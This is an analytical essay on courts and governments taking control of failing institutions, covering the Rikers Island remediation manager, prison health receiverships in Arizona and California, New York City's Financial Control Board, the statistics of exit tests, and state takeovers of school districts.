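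Incapacity is the hardest cause to fix from outside. A cap limits the damage and keeps the organisation from taking on more than it can manage, but it doesn't give staff the skills to repair a control. A monitor can explain what needs doing but can't order staff to do it. The regulator can require the organisation to hire people with the missing skills and set a deadline for results. If the repairs still fail even though the organisation had enough money and a good reason to finish them, more pressure is unlikely to help, and the regulator should consider putting someone else in charge.

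## How courts appoint a receiver

In the United States, a judge usually decides whether to put someone else in charge of a failing prison or jail. A court that finds a public agency breaking the law normally leaves the agency's own officials to fix the problem. If they disobey its orders, the court can hold the agency in contempt, which means finding that the agency broke a clear order and did not make a diligent effort to comply. The court can then fine the agency or jail the people responsible. A judge appoints a receiver as a last resort, when these measures have failed or the judge is convinced that they would fail.

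### The seven-part test

The usual test comes from a 2005 ruling on medical care in California's prisons. Laura Taylor Swain, the chief federal judge in Manhattan, applied it to New York City's jails in a case named after one of the plaintiffs, Mark Nunez. Swain (2025), in *Opinion and Order Regarding Appointment of a Nunez Remediation Manager*, lists seven questions:

- Are the plaintiffs suffering grave harm, or in immediate danger of it?
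- Has the court exhausted less extreme measures, or would they be futile?
- Would further insistence on the court's orders lead only to confrontation and delay?
- Does the organisation lack leaders who can turn it round in a reasonable time?
- Have its officials acted in bad faith?
- Are they wasting resources?
- Is a receiver likely to provide a fairly quick and efficient remedy?

The first two questions matter most, and a court can appoint a receiver without answering yes to all seven. Swain declined to decide whether New York had acted in bad faith, because conditions in the jails were unconstitutional whatever the motive.

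Most of the test concerns how badly things have gone under the current managers. Only the last question asks whether a receiver would do better, and judges have little evidence on that because American courts have put only about a dozen prisons and jails into receivership. Swain had nine years of evidence about the city's performance, but she could say only that it was hard to gauge how quickly a receiver would work and that she believed much faster progress was possible.

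The Prison Litigation Reform Act also limits what judges may order in prison cases. A remedy must be narrowly drawn, go no further than necessary to correct the violation, and be the least intrusive way of correcting it, so a judge has to justify each of a receiver's powers. Swain allowed control over staffing because she had found that mismanagement of staff was closely tied to violence, and control over purchasing partly because broken cell doors led to avoidable force. Higher courts enforce these limits. An appeals court sent the case about the jail in Hinds County, Mississippi, back to the trial judge, who had to examine whether the receiver's powers were narrow enough before issuing a new order in June 2025.

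### Nine years of orders at Rikers Island

The New York case began in 2012 and was the sixth class action over excessive force by staff in the city's jails, most of which are on Rikers Island. In October 2015 the city agreed to a consent judgment, a settlement that a court can enforce like any other order. It contained hundreds of provisions on matters such as the use of force, investigations and staff discipline. The two sides also agreed on a monitor.

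*Opinion and Order on Motion for Contempt* (Swain, 2024) reports that the monitor's team then filed more than 50 public reports and made over 700 recommendations. In its first nine compliance reports, the team repeatedly found the city in breach of central parts of the judgment. The court issued a further order in August 2020 and two more in late 2021, all with the city's consent.

In December 2021 the monitor's team concluded that more orders would not help, because the department lacked basics such as adequate supervision of staff, and trying to carry out hundreds of provisions at once would "simply immobilize" it. The city, the plaintiffs and the monitor then negotiated a shorter action plan, which the court approved in June 2022. In March 2023 Swain refused the plaintiffs' request for a contempt finding over delays in admitting new detainees, partly because such a finding would distract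 from the plan.

Two months later the monitor reported five deaths or serious injuries within about a month, and in July he reported no substantial progress on the plan. Swain issued five more orders that year. In November 2023, without telling the monitor, the department opened a special unit to reduce arson. He heard about it from an anonymous source. The department closed the unit in less than 24 hours. The same month, the plaintiffs and the federal government asked Swain to hold the city in contempt of 18 provisions and to appoint a receiver.

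The city opposed the request but mostly did not dispute the facts. On 27 November 2024 Swain held it in contempt of all 18 provisions. (amNewYork dates the finding to November 2023, when the plaintiffs filed their request.)

The main evidence was that violence had got worse. Staff used force 4,652 times in 2016, 8,184 times in 2021 and 6,784 times in 2023. The 2023 total was 46% higher than the 2016 total, even though the jails held far fewer people. The average monthly rate per 100 people in custody rose 136%, from 3.96 to 9.33. Some of the rise could reflect a change in who was in jail, since a smaller population may include a higher share of people accused of violent crimes. But the city had agreed in 2015 that the rate was then high enough to violate the constitution, and the rate had never fallen below its 2016 level.

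Swain also found that rates of self-harm and deaths in custody were higher than in 2015. The news site THE CITY counted 63 deaths between 2019 and 2024, according to Infobae's *Un proceso judicial de hasta siete años buscará poner fin* (2026).

### Why Swain rejected both sides' proposals

In its contempt ruling, the court told both sides to propose a remedy. The city wanted its correction commissioner, Lynelle Maginley-Liddie, to keep her job and also serve as "compliance director" for up to five years, during which only the court could remove her. The plaintiffs and the federal government wanted a receiver with power over everything in the court's orders.

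Swain first considered milder measures. Taxpayers would bear a fine, and the city already paid large sums over its jails, including $37.2 million for claims against the department in the 2022 fiscal year, without conditions improving. Jailing officials would do little to fix the way the department worked. A panel of three judges could order the release of detainees, but Swain thought this inappropriate while other remedies were available and public safety was a concern.

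The commissioner's record was the best argument against a receiver. According to the monitor, cooperation improved immediately when she took over in December 2023, and a consultant hired by the department warned that changing the leadership would cause delay. Swain replied that the jails were still dangerous well into the commissioner's second year, and that the department had repeatedly made small gains and then lost them. The city's proposal would have given the commissioner more independence, but she would still have reported to the mayor on ordinary business, and the department would not have had to change its structure, staff or practices. Swain's doubts about the department's management were well founded. Nine years after the consent judgment it could not supply an organisation chart, so she gave it 21 days to draw one up.

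Swain thought the plaintiffs' proposal too broad and said it lacked a plan for returning control to the city. In May 2025 she announced an independent "remediation manager" whose authority would cover only the 18 provisions. The city asked her to reconsider. She answered in October that it merely wanted to argue the issue again, according to the Queens Daily Eagle's *Federal judge refuses city's request to review Rikers receivership order* (2025).

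On 27 January 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026) named Nicholas Deml as receiver. Deml ran Vermont's prisons from 2021 to 2025 and earlier worked for the CIA. The formal order followed on 18 February, 27 months after the plaintiffs asked for a receiver. If staff kept using force at the 2023 rate, they used it about 15,000 times in those 27 months. Part of the delay came from a long extension the city requested so that its new commissioner could shape its response.

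### What the remediation manager may do

Under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Memorandum Order Concerning Revision of Proposed Remediation Manager Appointment Order* (2025), Deml can use any power the law gives the correction commissioner, to the extent needed to bring the city into compliance with the 18 provisions.

| Area | What the manager may do | What the city keeps |
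|---|---|---|
| Staff | Hire, dismiss, promote, discipline and deploy them | The choice of commissioner, whom the manager cannot dismiss |
| Running the jails | Change policies and give the commissioner orders on matters within the 18 provisions | The commissioner's authority over everything else |
| Contracts | Buy goods and services, and set the department's position on union contracts | Union agreements, which the manager cannot sign or cancel alone |
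| Legal obstacles | Ask the judge to override a law or contract | The right to argue against it |
| Money | Request more, and seek a court hearing if the city does not resolve the matter | The budget, though it must pay the manager's reasonable costs |

Suppose Deml wants to replace 500 faulty cell doors. He can order an inspection, move officers to the worst units and buy doors with money the department already has. If the money runs out, he has to consult the commissioner, tell the City Council's finance division and the mayor's budget office how much he needs, and go to Swain if they don't resolve the shortfall in time. If a purchasing law would delay the work by a year, he can't ignore it, but he can ask Swain to set it aside.

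Deml and his staff can enter any jail, interview employees and detainees in private, and read all the department's records except privileged legal communications. They have the same legal immunity as the court, and the city must cover their costs if someone sues them over their work.

The monitor stays in place, and neither he nor Deml answers to the other. Deml reports on his own work, but the monitor, rather than Deml, assesses whether the jails comply.

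### Whether this is a receivership

News outlets and lawyers differ on whether to call the Rikers manager a receiver. Kaye (2025), in *Judge details sweeping powers of receiver set to run Rikers*, uses the term, as do the plaintiffs' lawyers in The Legal Aid Society's *Legal Aid and Emery Celli Win Court Order* (2025). amNewYork counts Rikers as the thirteenth American jail or prison system to enter federal receivership since 1979. But Law360's *Judge Taps Ex-CIA, Corrections Pro To Clean Up NYC's Rikers* reports that Swain declined to appoint a receiver, and El Diario NY's *Nombran a nuevo gerente de remediación de Rikers Island* (2026) presents the job as a final attempt to force change without taking control of the jails away from the city entirely.

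Swain's wording supports both views. She avoided calling the manager a receiver and rejected the plaintiffs' version of a receivership, but she applied the test for appointing a receiver and gave the manager powers "commensurate to those of a receiver". The disagreement is mostly about whether a receiver must control the whole organisation. If taking over some of management's powers is enough, Deml is a receiver with a limited remit.

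### The first action plan and the first results

Deml has to work through a series of court-approved plans. Each now covers about one year, because the monitor argued that a single plan covering several years would be largely speculative. In May 2025 Swain wanted the city to comply within three years, but by December the target was seven.

Deml filed the first plan on 14 July 2026, to run until 30 June 2027. The Remediation Management Team's *The Remediation Action Plan* (2026) records 130 fires and 2,978 fights in the jails from January to May, or nearly one fire and about 20 fights a day. In one incident, an officer opened a door to a shared pantry without checking that the door on the other side was locked. It was unlocked, and the officer in the next unit had left his post for more than three minutes. Detainees went through the pantry, and nearly 30 people fought with broomsticks and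 mop buckets from unlocked cupboards. Both units resumed normal operation the next day, with no apparent change in practice.

The plan starts with basic security failures such as unlocked doors, abandoned posts and poor control of keys. It gave the department until 1 October 2026 to propose the order in which it would fix them. For each failure, the department must then write a plan that names a responsible official and includes a way to measure any change in what staff do. Deml also intends to redesign staffing at the department, which spent more than $370 million on overtime in the past fiscal year.

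In September 2021 the court ordered the department to produce a security plan by 11 October, covering unlocked doors, abandoned posts and control of keys. Almost five years later, Deml asked it for a list of priorities on the same subjects. Unlike the monitor, he can reject a poor plan and order staff to carry out a good one. He also has a reason to make the department do the planning, since it will one day have to run the jails without him. But if he mainly requests documents, he will be using little more than the monitor's methods.

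He has used his direct authority at least once, in May 2026, when he merged the department's scattered investigative units into one division under a senior official who reports to his team.

The monitor's reports since then have been discouraging. At about the time Deml was chosen, a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, had appointed a reform-minded commissioner, Stanley Richards, and the monitor had at first noted "a positive shift" in cooperation. But *NYC jail reform seemed on track* (Kost, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the monitor accused the department of trying "to evade transparency". He and his deputy also said that its leaders were not coordinating with each other and were rushing some plans while others stalled. The department had already acknowledged mistakes. About two weeks later the monitor reported that the department "remains in a state of crisis", according to *Mamdani names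 re-entry specialist as chair of Rikers oversight board* (Kost, 2026). *An ‘ongoing risk of harm’ on Rikers Island persists, says federal monitor* (Lau, 2026) reported a further warning on 3 December.

It is too early to judge Deml by the level of violence. The figures for January to May 2026 largely describe the jails as he found them, and his first plan was less than five months old in early December. The September letter is more worrying, because it describes evasion under a commissioner who supports reform and a manager who can give him orders. One argument for a receiver was that the city's leaders were unwilling or unable to cooperate. If the same behaviour continues after the leaders change, the cause is probably lower in the department, and Deml will have to use his powers over its staff.

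### Arizona's prison health care

Federal judge Roslyn Silver made a similar decision in Arizona on 19 February 2026, when she ordered a receivership. Prisoners had sued the state in 2012 over medical and mental health care, and in 2022 Silver ruled that the state was violating their rights. Kroll (2026), in *The Price of Prolonged Noncompliance*, notes that more than a decade of monitoring, fines and court directives preceded the receivership. This lends some support to Swain's decision not to try fines in New York.

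On 17 July the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona (2026) appointed Annette Chambers-Smith, who had run Ohio's prisons, as receiver for health care in Arizona's state prisons, but not for the prisons themselves. According to ACLU of Arizona's *Federal Judge Appoints Former Ohio Corrections Leader as Receiver*, the state's own corrections department nominated her. Even so, when Judge Silver paused the appointment for seven days to give the state time to appeal, it filed an appeal within hours, according to News From The States.

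Courts took similar steps elsewhere in 2025. A court issued the new order for the Hinds County jail, and in April a judge named a prospective receiver for mental health care in California's prisons.

### The democratic objection

New Yorkers can't vote out Deml or Swain as they could a mayor who neglects the jails. Deml can override the commissioner their mayor chose, and they pay for his team. He can also ask a judge to suspend laws their representatives passed. He needs the court's permission to give interviews about his work or testify before the City Council, even though the council must fund his plans. The public gets a written report from him twice a year.

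Some elected officials have objected to such takeovers. Eric Adams, then New York's mayor, opposed Swain's ruling, and the president of Arizona's Senate opposed Silver's, according to 960 The Patriot's *Senate president opposes Arizona prison health care ruling*.

Swain's answer is partly that the city agreed to the 2015 judgment and to most of the orders that followed, so she was enforcing promises that elected governments had made. She also concluded that ordinary political accountability had failed, and that nine years of experience left "no doubt" that relying on people who answer mainly to politicians would bring only more confrontation and delay. When the city objected to paying the manager's legal costs, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York replied that the city faced this expense only because it had failed to comply for a decade.

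The point about accountability is persuasive. Judging by the figures on force, the jails held about 6,000 people in 2023, less than 0.1% of the city's population. A mayor can neglect a group that small for years without losing an election, and constitutional rights exist partly to protect people the majority has little reason to care about. It also matters that Swain left the commissioner in place and limited the manager to the areas where the city had broken its promises.

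Her answer is weaker on money. In his first plan, Deml estimates that community programmes in the jails need $50 million in the department's annual budget. That may be a good use of the money, but neither he nor Swain has to decide which other service should get less. To address this, the order sends him to the city's budget officials first, but if they refuse, the dispute can end up before the judge who appointed him.

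Many of the city's politicians did not object to the takeover. The Queens Daily Eagle's *Rikers will be taken over by an independent receiver, judge rules* reported that Adams was in the minority among the 2025 mayoral candidates, several of whom called the ruling difficult but necessary. Mamdani, who won, has promised to work closely with Deml. Their support makes the takeover easier to defend but doesn't fully answer the objection, because politicians may be glad to hand over a problem that has embarrassed every recent mayor.

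## How outside control ends

Swain objected to the plaintiffs' plan for Rikers partly because it did not explain how the city would regain control of its jails. An exit is hard to plan because the evidence that the outsider can leave comes from a period when the outsider is still there. If violence falls under a receiver who can dismiss officers, the figures alone would not show whether the department has learned to run safe jails or the officers are behaving better because the receiver is watching.

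Sometimes an outsider replaces an organisation's internal controls without repairing them. Suppose a monitor reads every large payment at a bank before it goes out and asks managers to stop the bad ones. The bank's losses fall to almost nothing, but they return when the monitor leaves. The staff may have learned nothing, and they may even have checked less carefully because they expected the monitor to catch their mistakes.

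An outsider who leaves too early may have to start again a few years later. If the outsider stays too long, the organisation keeps paying for the outsider's work, and its managers never practise running the organisation alone.

### What an exit test can measure

The easiest exit test to check is whether the organisation has completed a list of tasks. Wells Fargo, for example, had to improve its governance and complete an outside review before the Federal Reserve lifted its asset cap. With this kind of test, an organisation knows exactly what it has to do, but it can finish every task and still fail at its work if the list was wrong or staff ignore the new procedures.

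A test based on outcomes, such as deaths or losses, measures what the public cares about. But outcomes also depend on luck and on things the organisation doesn't control, so one good year may mean little. Requiring a sustained record reduces the role of luck but makes the wait longer. It also gives managers a strong reason to hide an incident in the last month before the record is complete, so someone other than the managers needs to count the incidents.

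Elapsed time is the weakest test for ending outside control, because it doesn't show whether the organisation's controls have been fixed. Time limits, such as those in the directions to English councils, protect the organisation from an outsider who would otherwise stay indefinitely. A time limit works better as a date on which somebody must justify continuing the control than as an automatic end to it.

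### How long a clean record has to be

Suppose an inspector tests a control 100 times and it never fails. If its true failure rate is 1%, the chance of it passing every test is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so the result is weak evidence that the rate is below 1%. With 300 tests that chance falls to 5%, so if the control passes them all, the inspector can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%.

If each test fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. For small failure rates, this bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To show a failure rate below 1%, the inspector needs about 300 tests if none fail and about 470 if one does.

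If an organisation's incidents arrive at random, at an average of λ a year, the chance of none in *t* years is e^(−λ*t*), which falls to 5% when λ*t* is about 3. It therefore takes six years without an incident to show that they happen less than once every two years on average. If half of all incidents go unnoticed, it takes twelve years without a detected incident.

Few interventions outside prisons are meant to last that long. An organisation that has fixed nothing and still has a serious incident every two years on average has a 37% chance of having none during a two-year intervention, and a 22% chance during a three-year one. Boeing was two days from the end of its three-year agreement when a panel blew out of a 737 MAX.

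During a short intervention, a monitor can get better evidence by testing the controls deliberately. Suppose criminals send a company ten forged payment requests a year, and its staff miss 1% of them. The company then loses money about once every ten years, and a monitor who only waited for losses would need 30 years without one to show that the miss rate was below 1%. If the monitor instead sent the company 300 forged requests in a year, about six a week, and staff stopped them all, that one year would be enough to show it.

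The testing works only if the forgeries resemble real ones and staff can't tell that they are tests. The forgeries also have to differ from each other, since 300 copies of one forgery are closer to one test than to 300. The monitor should run the tests after handing the checking back to the company, because the aim is to find out how staff perform alone.

Testers can only test for failures they think of, so the record of real incidents still matters. A year without an incident is weak evidence that the internal controls work, but one incident of a kind the tests missed is a good reason to postpone the end of outside control and redesign the tests.

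Such a strict standard will also keep some organisations under outside control when they deserve to leave it. A control with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half what the standard allows, has only a 22% chance of passing 300 tests in a row. That may be acceptable if failing means another six months with a monitor. It is harder to defend if failing keeps an elected government out of power, so a receiver might hand back control on weaker evidence and stay on to watch.

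### California's prison medical care

California has been returning control of medical care to its prisons in this way since 2015. In 2001, prisoners sued over their care, and the state settled in 2002. Three years later, according to Prison Legal News' *Ninth Circuit Rebuffs California's Attempt to Terminate CDCR Medical Receivership*, no prison had carried out the agreed measures. A federal court found that a prisoner was dying needlessly every six to seven days, and in February 2006 it put a receiver in charge of medical care. The receiver could hire and dismiss medical staff, sign contracts and ask the court to waive state laws. Clark Kelso has held the job for most of the time since.

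Care improved but became much more expensive. LAO (2023), the office that advises California's legislature on the budget, calculated that annual medical spending per prisoner rose from $7,400 in 2005–06 to $32,700 in 2021–22, after adjusting for inflation. Health care posts rose from about 3 to 15 per 100 prisoners, and the receiver raised doctors' base pay from $150,000 to as much as $300,000.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Modifying Receivership Transition Plan* (2015) credits Kelso with eliminating deaths that were definitely or likely preventable in 2013, though the judge added that it was too early to know whether this would last. But in October 2023, after more than 17 years of receivership, the state's inspector general rated care adequate at 23 prisons, inadequate at 11 and proficient at none. The effect of the receiver's work is also hard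 to separate from that of reduced crowding, which judges ordered in the same period. According to *Plata v. Newsom*, a page by the prisoners' lawyers at the Prison Law Office, the prison population has fallen from about 160,000 in 2006 to about 86,000 now.

The 2015 order set up the procedure for handing back prisons one at a time. The inspector general examines a prison's medical care, and Kelso then uses the inspection and his own data to decide whether the prison is ready. If it is, the state takes over, but Kelso must consider at least once a month whether to revoke any handover. Either side can challenge his decisions in court. The prisoners' lawyers challenged his decision on one prison, the California Correctional Center, and lost (*Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion to Reverse Delegation*).

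Kelso's role becomes more like a monitor's with each prison he returns, but the court chose to keep him as a receiver until the case ends, because a monitor could not take a prison back. This deals fairly well with the problem of the outsider's presence, since each returned prison has to manage its own medical care and Kelso can step in quickly if it fails.

LAO describes the current exit test, which dates from October 2021. Kelso must first return every prison and all the head-office functions. If he then revokes nothing for a year and the prisoners' lawyers raise no further objection, the receivership ends. The state has about 30 open prisons, so a clean year would provide about 30 prison-years of evidence. By the 3/*n* rule, this would show that a prison relapses less than once every ten years on average. The evidence is somewhat weaker than this, because the prisons share a budget and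 a head office and could all get worse together.

The state got 19 prisons back between 2015 and 2018 but only two more by November 2023. Kelso (2026), in *Notice of Filing of Receiver's Sixty-Second Tri-Annual Report*, puts the total at 31 by June 2026, three of which have since closed. Three prisons remained under his control in October, according to the Prison Law Office, and he kept his authority over statewide medical matters. The receivership therefore can't end before late 2027, more than 21 years after it began.

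The most recent return of a prison raises doubts about the test. On 3 March 2026 Kelso gave back the California Health Care Facility in Stockton, which treats prisoners with the most severe conditions. In the same four-month reporting period, the inspector general rated its care inadequate on both parts of the inspection. Kelso does not say whether the rating came before the return. In 2023 LAO thought he was unlikely to return a prison with such a rating. He may have had good reasons, since the court lets him weigh other data, but an outsider who departs from the inspector's rating should explain why in public, so that others can tell whether the prison met the standard or the standard was lowered.

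San Quentin, which the state regained control of in 2017, also received inadequate ratings in that period. The ratings could reflect a relapse or a tougher inspection. The power to revoke the state's control exists for results like these.

Some of the improvement also depends on powers that will expire with the receivership. The receiver used waivers of state law to raise pay and sign contracts faster, so the exit test requires the state to change its laws and regulations to minimise the need for waivers. Staffing is still fragile. In April 2026, 15 of 31 prisons had filled less than three-quarters of their permanent posts for doctors and other providers, and many relied on contractors and remote appointments to cover vacancies.

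The repair of medical care also did not spread to the rest of the prison system. In September 2025 a federal court appointed a second receiver, for the prisons' mental health care (LAO, 2026).

### New York's Financial Control Board

An outsider can leave sooner if it can easily come back. In 1975 New York City could no longer borrow, after years of covering its deficits with short-term loans. The state created a Financial Control Board, chaired by the governor, with the power to reject the city's financial plans, contracts and borrowing. The board limited spending but let the city choose its priorities within those limits (McMahon, 2020, *Taking Control*).

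New York State (2025) sets out the exit test in its Financial Emergency Act. Federal guarantees of the city's debt had to end, and the city had to go three years in a row without a deficit under standard accounting rules. The city and state comptrollers, who are their chief financial officers, also had to certify that the city could meet its needs by borrowing from the public. This was a good requirement to add, because lenders risk their own money when they judge a borrower. The city met the test in 1986, and the board lost its active powers.

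The law also created a dormant trigger, a condition that would bring outside control back without a new political decision. The board had to reimpose control if any of these things happened or was about to happen:

- The city failed to make a payment on its debt.
- It ran an operating deficit of more than $100 million.
- It issued short-term debt in breach of the act.
- It broke the act in another way that substantially impaired its ability to repay its debts or balance its budget.
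- The comptrollers could no longer certify that it could borrow from the public.

The board had to decide each year whether any of the five had occurred, and publish its answer.

An early exit is less risky if a dormant trigger can quickly restore outside control after a relapse. Suppose an outsider costs $20 million a year, and a relapse would cost $100 million a year until control is restored. The chance of a relapse is 20% if the outsider leaves now and 10% if they stay another year. If restoring control takes three years, the expected cost of a relapse is $60 million if the outsider leaves now and $30 million if they leave next year. The extra year saves $30 million and costs $20 million, so the outsider should stay. If restoring control takes three months, the expected costs fall to $5 million and $2.5 million. The extra year then saves only $2.5 million, so the outsider should leave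 now.

The threat also seems to have influenced the city's politics. When New York's finances worsened in 1990, the governor warned of a takeover, and the city budgeted under that threat for most of 1991. In 1992 the board's staff judged the new budget viable, and the board never had to resume control. Ed Koch, mayor for most of the original control period, complained about the board in public but privately credited it with helping him resist spending demands.

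But the trigger failed in the 2002 fiscal year, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. McMahon puts the city's deficit that year at ten times the limit, but the comptrollers let the city count borrowed money as revenue, and the board did not reimpose control. Leniency was understandable after the attacks, but the law had no exception for emergencies, so officials got round it by accounting for the deficit loosely. The threshold was also fixed in dollars, and by 2020 $100 million was about 0.1% of the city's spending. Officials will be reluctant to take over a city for missing its budget by so little.

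The automatic trigger no longer exists. The New York City Independent Budget Office's *Dawn of a New Era* (2007) warned that it would expire in July 2008, and McMahon confirms that the legislature declined to renew it. The board can now only ask the legislature to declare a new control period. The act has been extended to at least 2035, but it still bars any control period from continuing past 1 July 2008.

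In 2005 voters wrote several of the act's requirements into the city charter, including a balanced budget at the end of each year and a four-year financial plan. The board still meets to review the city's finances. At its August 2026 meeting, the city comptroller projected a gap of $7.25 billion in the 2028 fiscal year and said that the city's plan relied on $6.1 billion of short-term and one-time measures (Levine, 2026, *Comptroller Levine Remarks to the Financial Control Board*). This might not have set off even the old trigger, because a city can use one-time measures to keep its reported deficit under $100 million while the underlying gap remains.

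## Whether takeovers improve organisations

The effect of a takeover is hard to measure because governments usually take over an organisation when its results are at their worst. A terrible year is often partly bad luck, which tends not to last, so an organisation may improve after a takeover for reasons unrelated to its new managers.

### Regression to the mean

Suppose 1,000 organisations get a score every year. Half have a true quality of 50 and half have 60, and luck adds or subtracts 10 points with equal probability. About 250 organisations will score 40, the lowest possible score. All of these have a true quality of 50 and had bad luck. The next year about half of them will score 40 and half 60, so their average will rise from 40 to about 50 even if nobody intervenes. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

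Now suppose the state picks 125 of the 250 organisations at random and takes them over, and the new managers add 3 points. The average score of these organisations rises by 13 points, while the average of the other 125 rises by 10. Subtracting the second rise from the first gives the effect of the takeovers, 3 points. Researchers call this method difference-in-differences.

The method needs a suitable comparison group. The 750 organisations that scored above 40 averaged 60, partly because many of them had been lucky, and their average will fall to about 57 the next year. A researcher who used them for comparison would estimate the takeover's effect at more than 16 points. Averaging several earlier years also helps, instead of starting from one bad year, because the 250 organisations averaged 50 in other years.

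Comparisons can also understate a takeover's effect. If a school district was getting steadily worse, a receiver who stops the decline has helped, but a comparison with stable districts will miss this. Researchers therefore check whether the two groups had parallel trends before the takeover.

### State takeovers of school districts

American schools provide some of the best evidence, because pupils take standardised tests every year and most districts stay under local control. *Evaluating Education Governance* (Schueler and Bleiberg, 2022) tracked every state takeover of a school district from the late 1980s to 2016. It estimated how the 35 takeovers between 2011 and 2016 affected test scores by comparing each district with similar ones in the same state.

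Schueler and Bleiberg found that state takeovers had no academic benefit on average. English scores generally fell in the first few years, and by the fourth year there was no effect, according to Chalkbeat's *Struggling schools don’t get a boost from state takeovers, study shows*. There was no clear effect on maths scores.

Schueler later studied 45 takeovers between 2010 and 2018 and again found no evidence of long-run improvement, which matters because four years may be too short to turn round a school system. Chalkbeat reported that, if anything, scores slipped slightly.

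The effects of takeovers varied widely around the average. Camden in New Jersey and Lawrence in Massachusetts improved, but just as many districts got worse compared with others in their states, including East St. Louis in Illinois. *Do state takeovers of school districts work?* (Schueler, Lyon and Bleiberg, 2023) reports that takeovers did the most harm in districts that had been performing relatively well. This makes sense if a takeover disrupts whatever was working, but some of the pattern could be regression to the mean, because the lowest scores are the most likely to reflect bad luck and to rise without a takeover. Results were also worse in majority-Black districts than in majority-Latino ones.

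The studies may understate the benefits of takeovers. If the threat of a takeover makes other districts work harder, the comparison group improves too. Chalkbeat notes that the 2022 study did not examine this. Takeovers also vary widely. One state may replace half the principals while another changes little except who is in charge, so an average effect near zero is weak evidence about any particular plan.

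Takeovers have done more for districts' finances than for their test scores. States cited financial problems, their most common reason, in 68% of the 139 takeovers over three decades, and poor academic performance in 46%. Lyon, Bleiberg and Schueler (2024) studied the financial results with a similar before-and-after comparison in *How State Takeovers of School Districts Affect Education Finance, 1990 to 2019*. Annual spending rose by nearly $2,000 per pupil in the five years after a takeover, according to Education Week's *State Takeovers of School Districts Still Happen. New Research Questions Their Value* (2024). Most of the increase went on employee benefits and debt, which appears to have made the districts more solvent. Spending the money this way may also explain why scores did not rise, since paying off debt does not improve teaching. Majority-Black districts got very little of the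 increase.

### Lawrence and the attempts to repeat it

Lawrence is a poor industrial city north of Boston whose schools had about 13,000 pupils in 2011. That autumn the state put the district into receivership. The receiver, Jeffrey Riley, took over all the powers of the superintendent and the elected school committee, and began the main reforms in the 2012–13 school year.

Schueler, Goodman and Deming (2017), in *Can States Take Over and Turn Around School Districts?*, compared Lawrence with more than 50 other mostly low-income districts in Massachusetts. The raw averages already show the main result, that maths scores rose more in Lawrence. Scores are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely pupils' scores vary, and zero is roughly the state average. Lawrence's average maths score gained 0.25, from −0.76 in the five years before the reforms to −0.51 in the two years after they began.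 The other districts gained 0.04, from −0.47 to −0.43, so Lawrence gained 0.21 more.

The researchers' preferred estimate comes from following the same pupils over time, so it does not depend on who moved in or out. The estimated gain in maths was 0.29 standard deviations by the second year, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.20 to 0.37. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move the average Lawrence pupil from about the 22nd percentile in the state to the 32nd. The estimated gain in reading was only 0.07 standard deviations, and its confidence interval just includes zero.

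Chance is unlikely to explain the maths gain. The state acted on the spring 2011 results, and if those had been low by chance, scores should have recovered in spring 2012, before the reforms began. Instead, maths scores were fairly flat until 2013, apart from a rise in 2010. But with only one district under receivership, anything else that happened in Lawrence in those years could also have affected the estimate, and the confidence interval doesn't fully account for that risk.

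It is harder to say which part of the takeover worked, because Riley changed many things at once. He replaced 36% of principals in the first year and another 20% in the second. He dismissed only about 8% of teachers before the first year, but after resignations and retirements a third were new. He cut the central office, gave stronger schools more freedom, raised teachers' pay and lengthened the school year by at least 200 hours for most pupils.

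The most promising single measure was a week of lessons in the school holidays. Teachers chosen for their record taught groups of 10 to 12 struggling pupils one subject for about 25 hours. Maths gains were roughly twice as large for pupils who attended, and only those pupils gained in reading. However, principals chose who attended, and the district advised them to pick pupils likely to turn up and behave, so some of these pupils might have improved more than their classmates without the lessons. A later field experiment with similar holiday lessons in Springfield, another Massachusetts city, also found higher test scores, which makes it more credible that the lessons caused the gains. A district could offer such lessons without a takeover.

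Massachusetts then tried to repeat its success. It took over Holyoke and Southbridge, while Springfield avoided a takeover by agreeing to let a board of local officials and state appointees run a group of its struggling schools. Schueler, Nigro and Wang followed these three places and Lawrence until 2019 in *Can States Sustain and Replicate School District Improvement?* Lawrence mostly kept its gains, with an average effect in maths of 0.21 standard deviations over seven years. The effect grew for three years, levelled off, and then shrank in the last two, when the state had begun handing power to a board with local members and a new superintendent arrived.

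Springfield's schools also improved, but they were already on a different trend from the comparison schools, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Holyoke and Southbridge each got worse by 0.22 standard deviations in maths, almost exactly as much as Lawrence had improved. Southbridge's reforms were only getting started when the study ended. More time doesn't seem to have helped Holyoke, though. CommonWealth Beacon's *State exit from Holyoke puts spotlight on underwhelming takeover record* found that achievement there was still among the lowest in the state when control returned to the district.

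### Houston since 2023

Texas took over Houston's schools in 2023 because of repeated failures at one high school, Wheatley. The state appointed a board of managers and a superintendent, Mike Miles, who introduced a standardised curriculum, longer school days and higher pay at about half the schools. Unlike Riley, he gave these schools less freedom rather than more.

The district's school ratings have risen sharply. Before the reforms, 121 schools had a D or an F, according to district figures (Fox News, *Texas’ largest school district sees test scores soar after state takeover*). In August 2026, 14 did, and 92 had an A (KERA News, *Texas schools see modest improvement in 2026 A-F ratings*, 2026). The district also reports substantial gains on state reading and maths tests.

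Regression to the mean probably explains little of this. Texas took over the whole district because of Wheatley's record, so there was no special reason to expect that the other 270 or so schools had scored low by chance. A general rise in Texas scores explains some of it, because about a quarter of districts and schools across the state improved their grade in 2026 alone. In Dallas, which has an elected board, 94% of graded schools got a C or better, compared with 95% in Houston, but only 21% got an A, compared with 35% in Houston. These figures compare levels of performance, not gains, so they can't show how much the takeover added.

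Another possible explanation is that weaker pupils left. *Houston ISD's state takeover playbook is costing a fortune* (Dey and Reid, 2026) reports that the district has lost 21,000 pupils since the takeover began. If a tenth of a district's pupils leave, and they score half a standard deviation below those who stay, the average rises by 0.05 standard deviations, about a sixth of the second-year maths gain in Lawrence. Departures could therefore inflate the results, but they are unlikely to explain most of a gain as large as Lawrence's.

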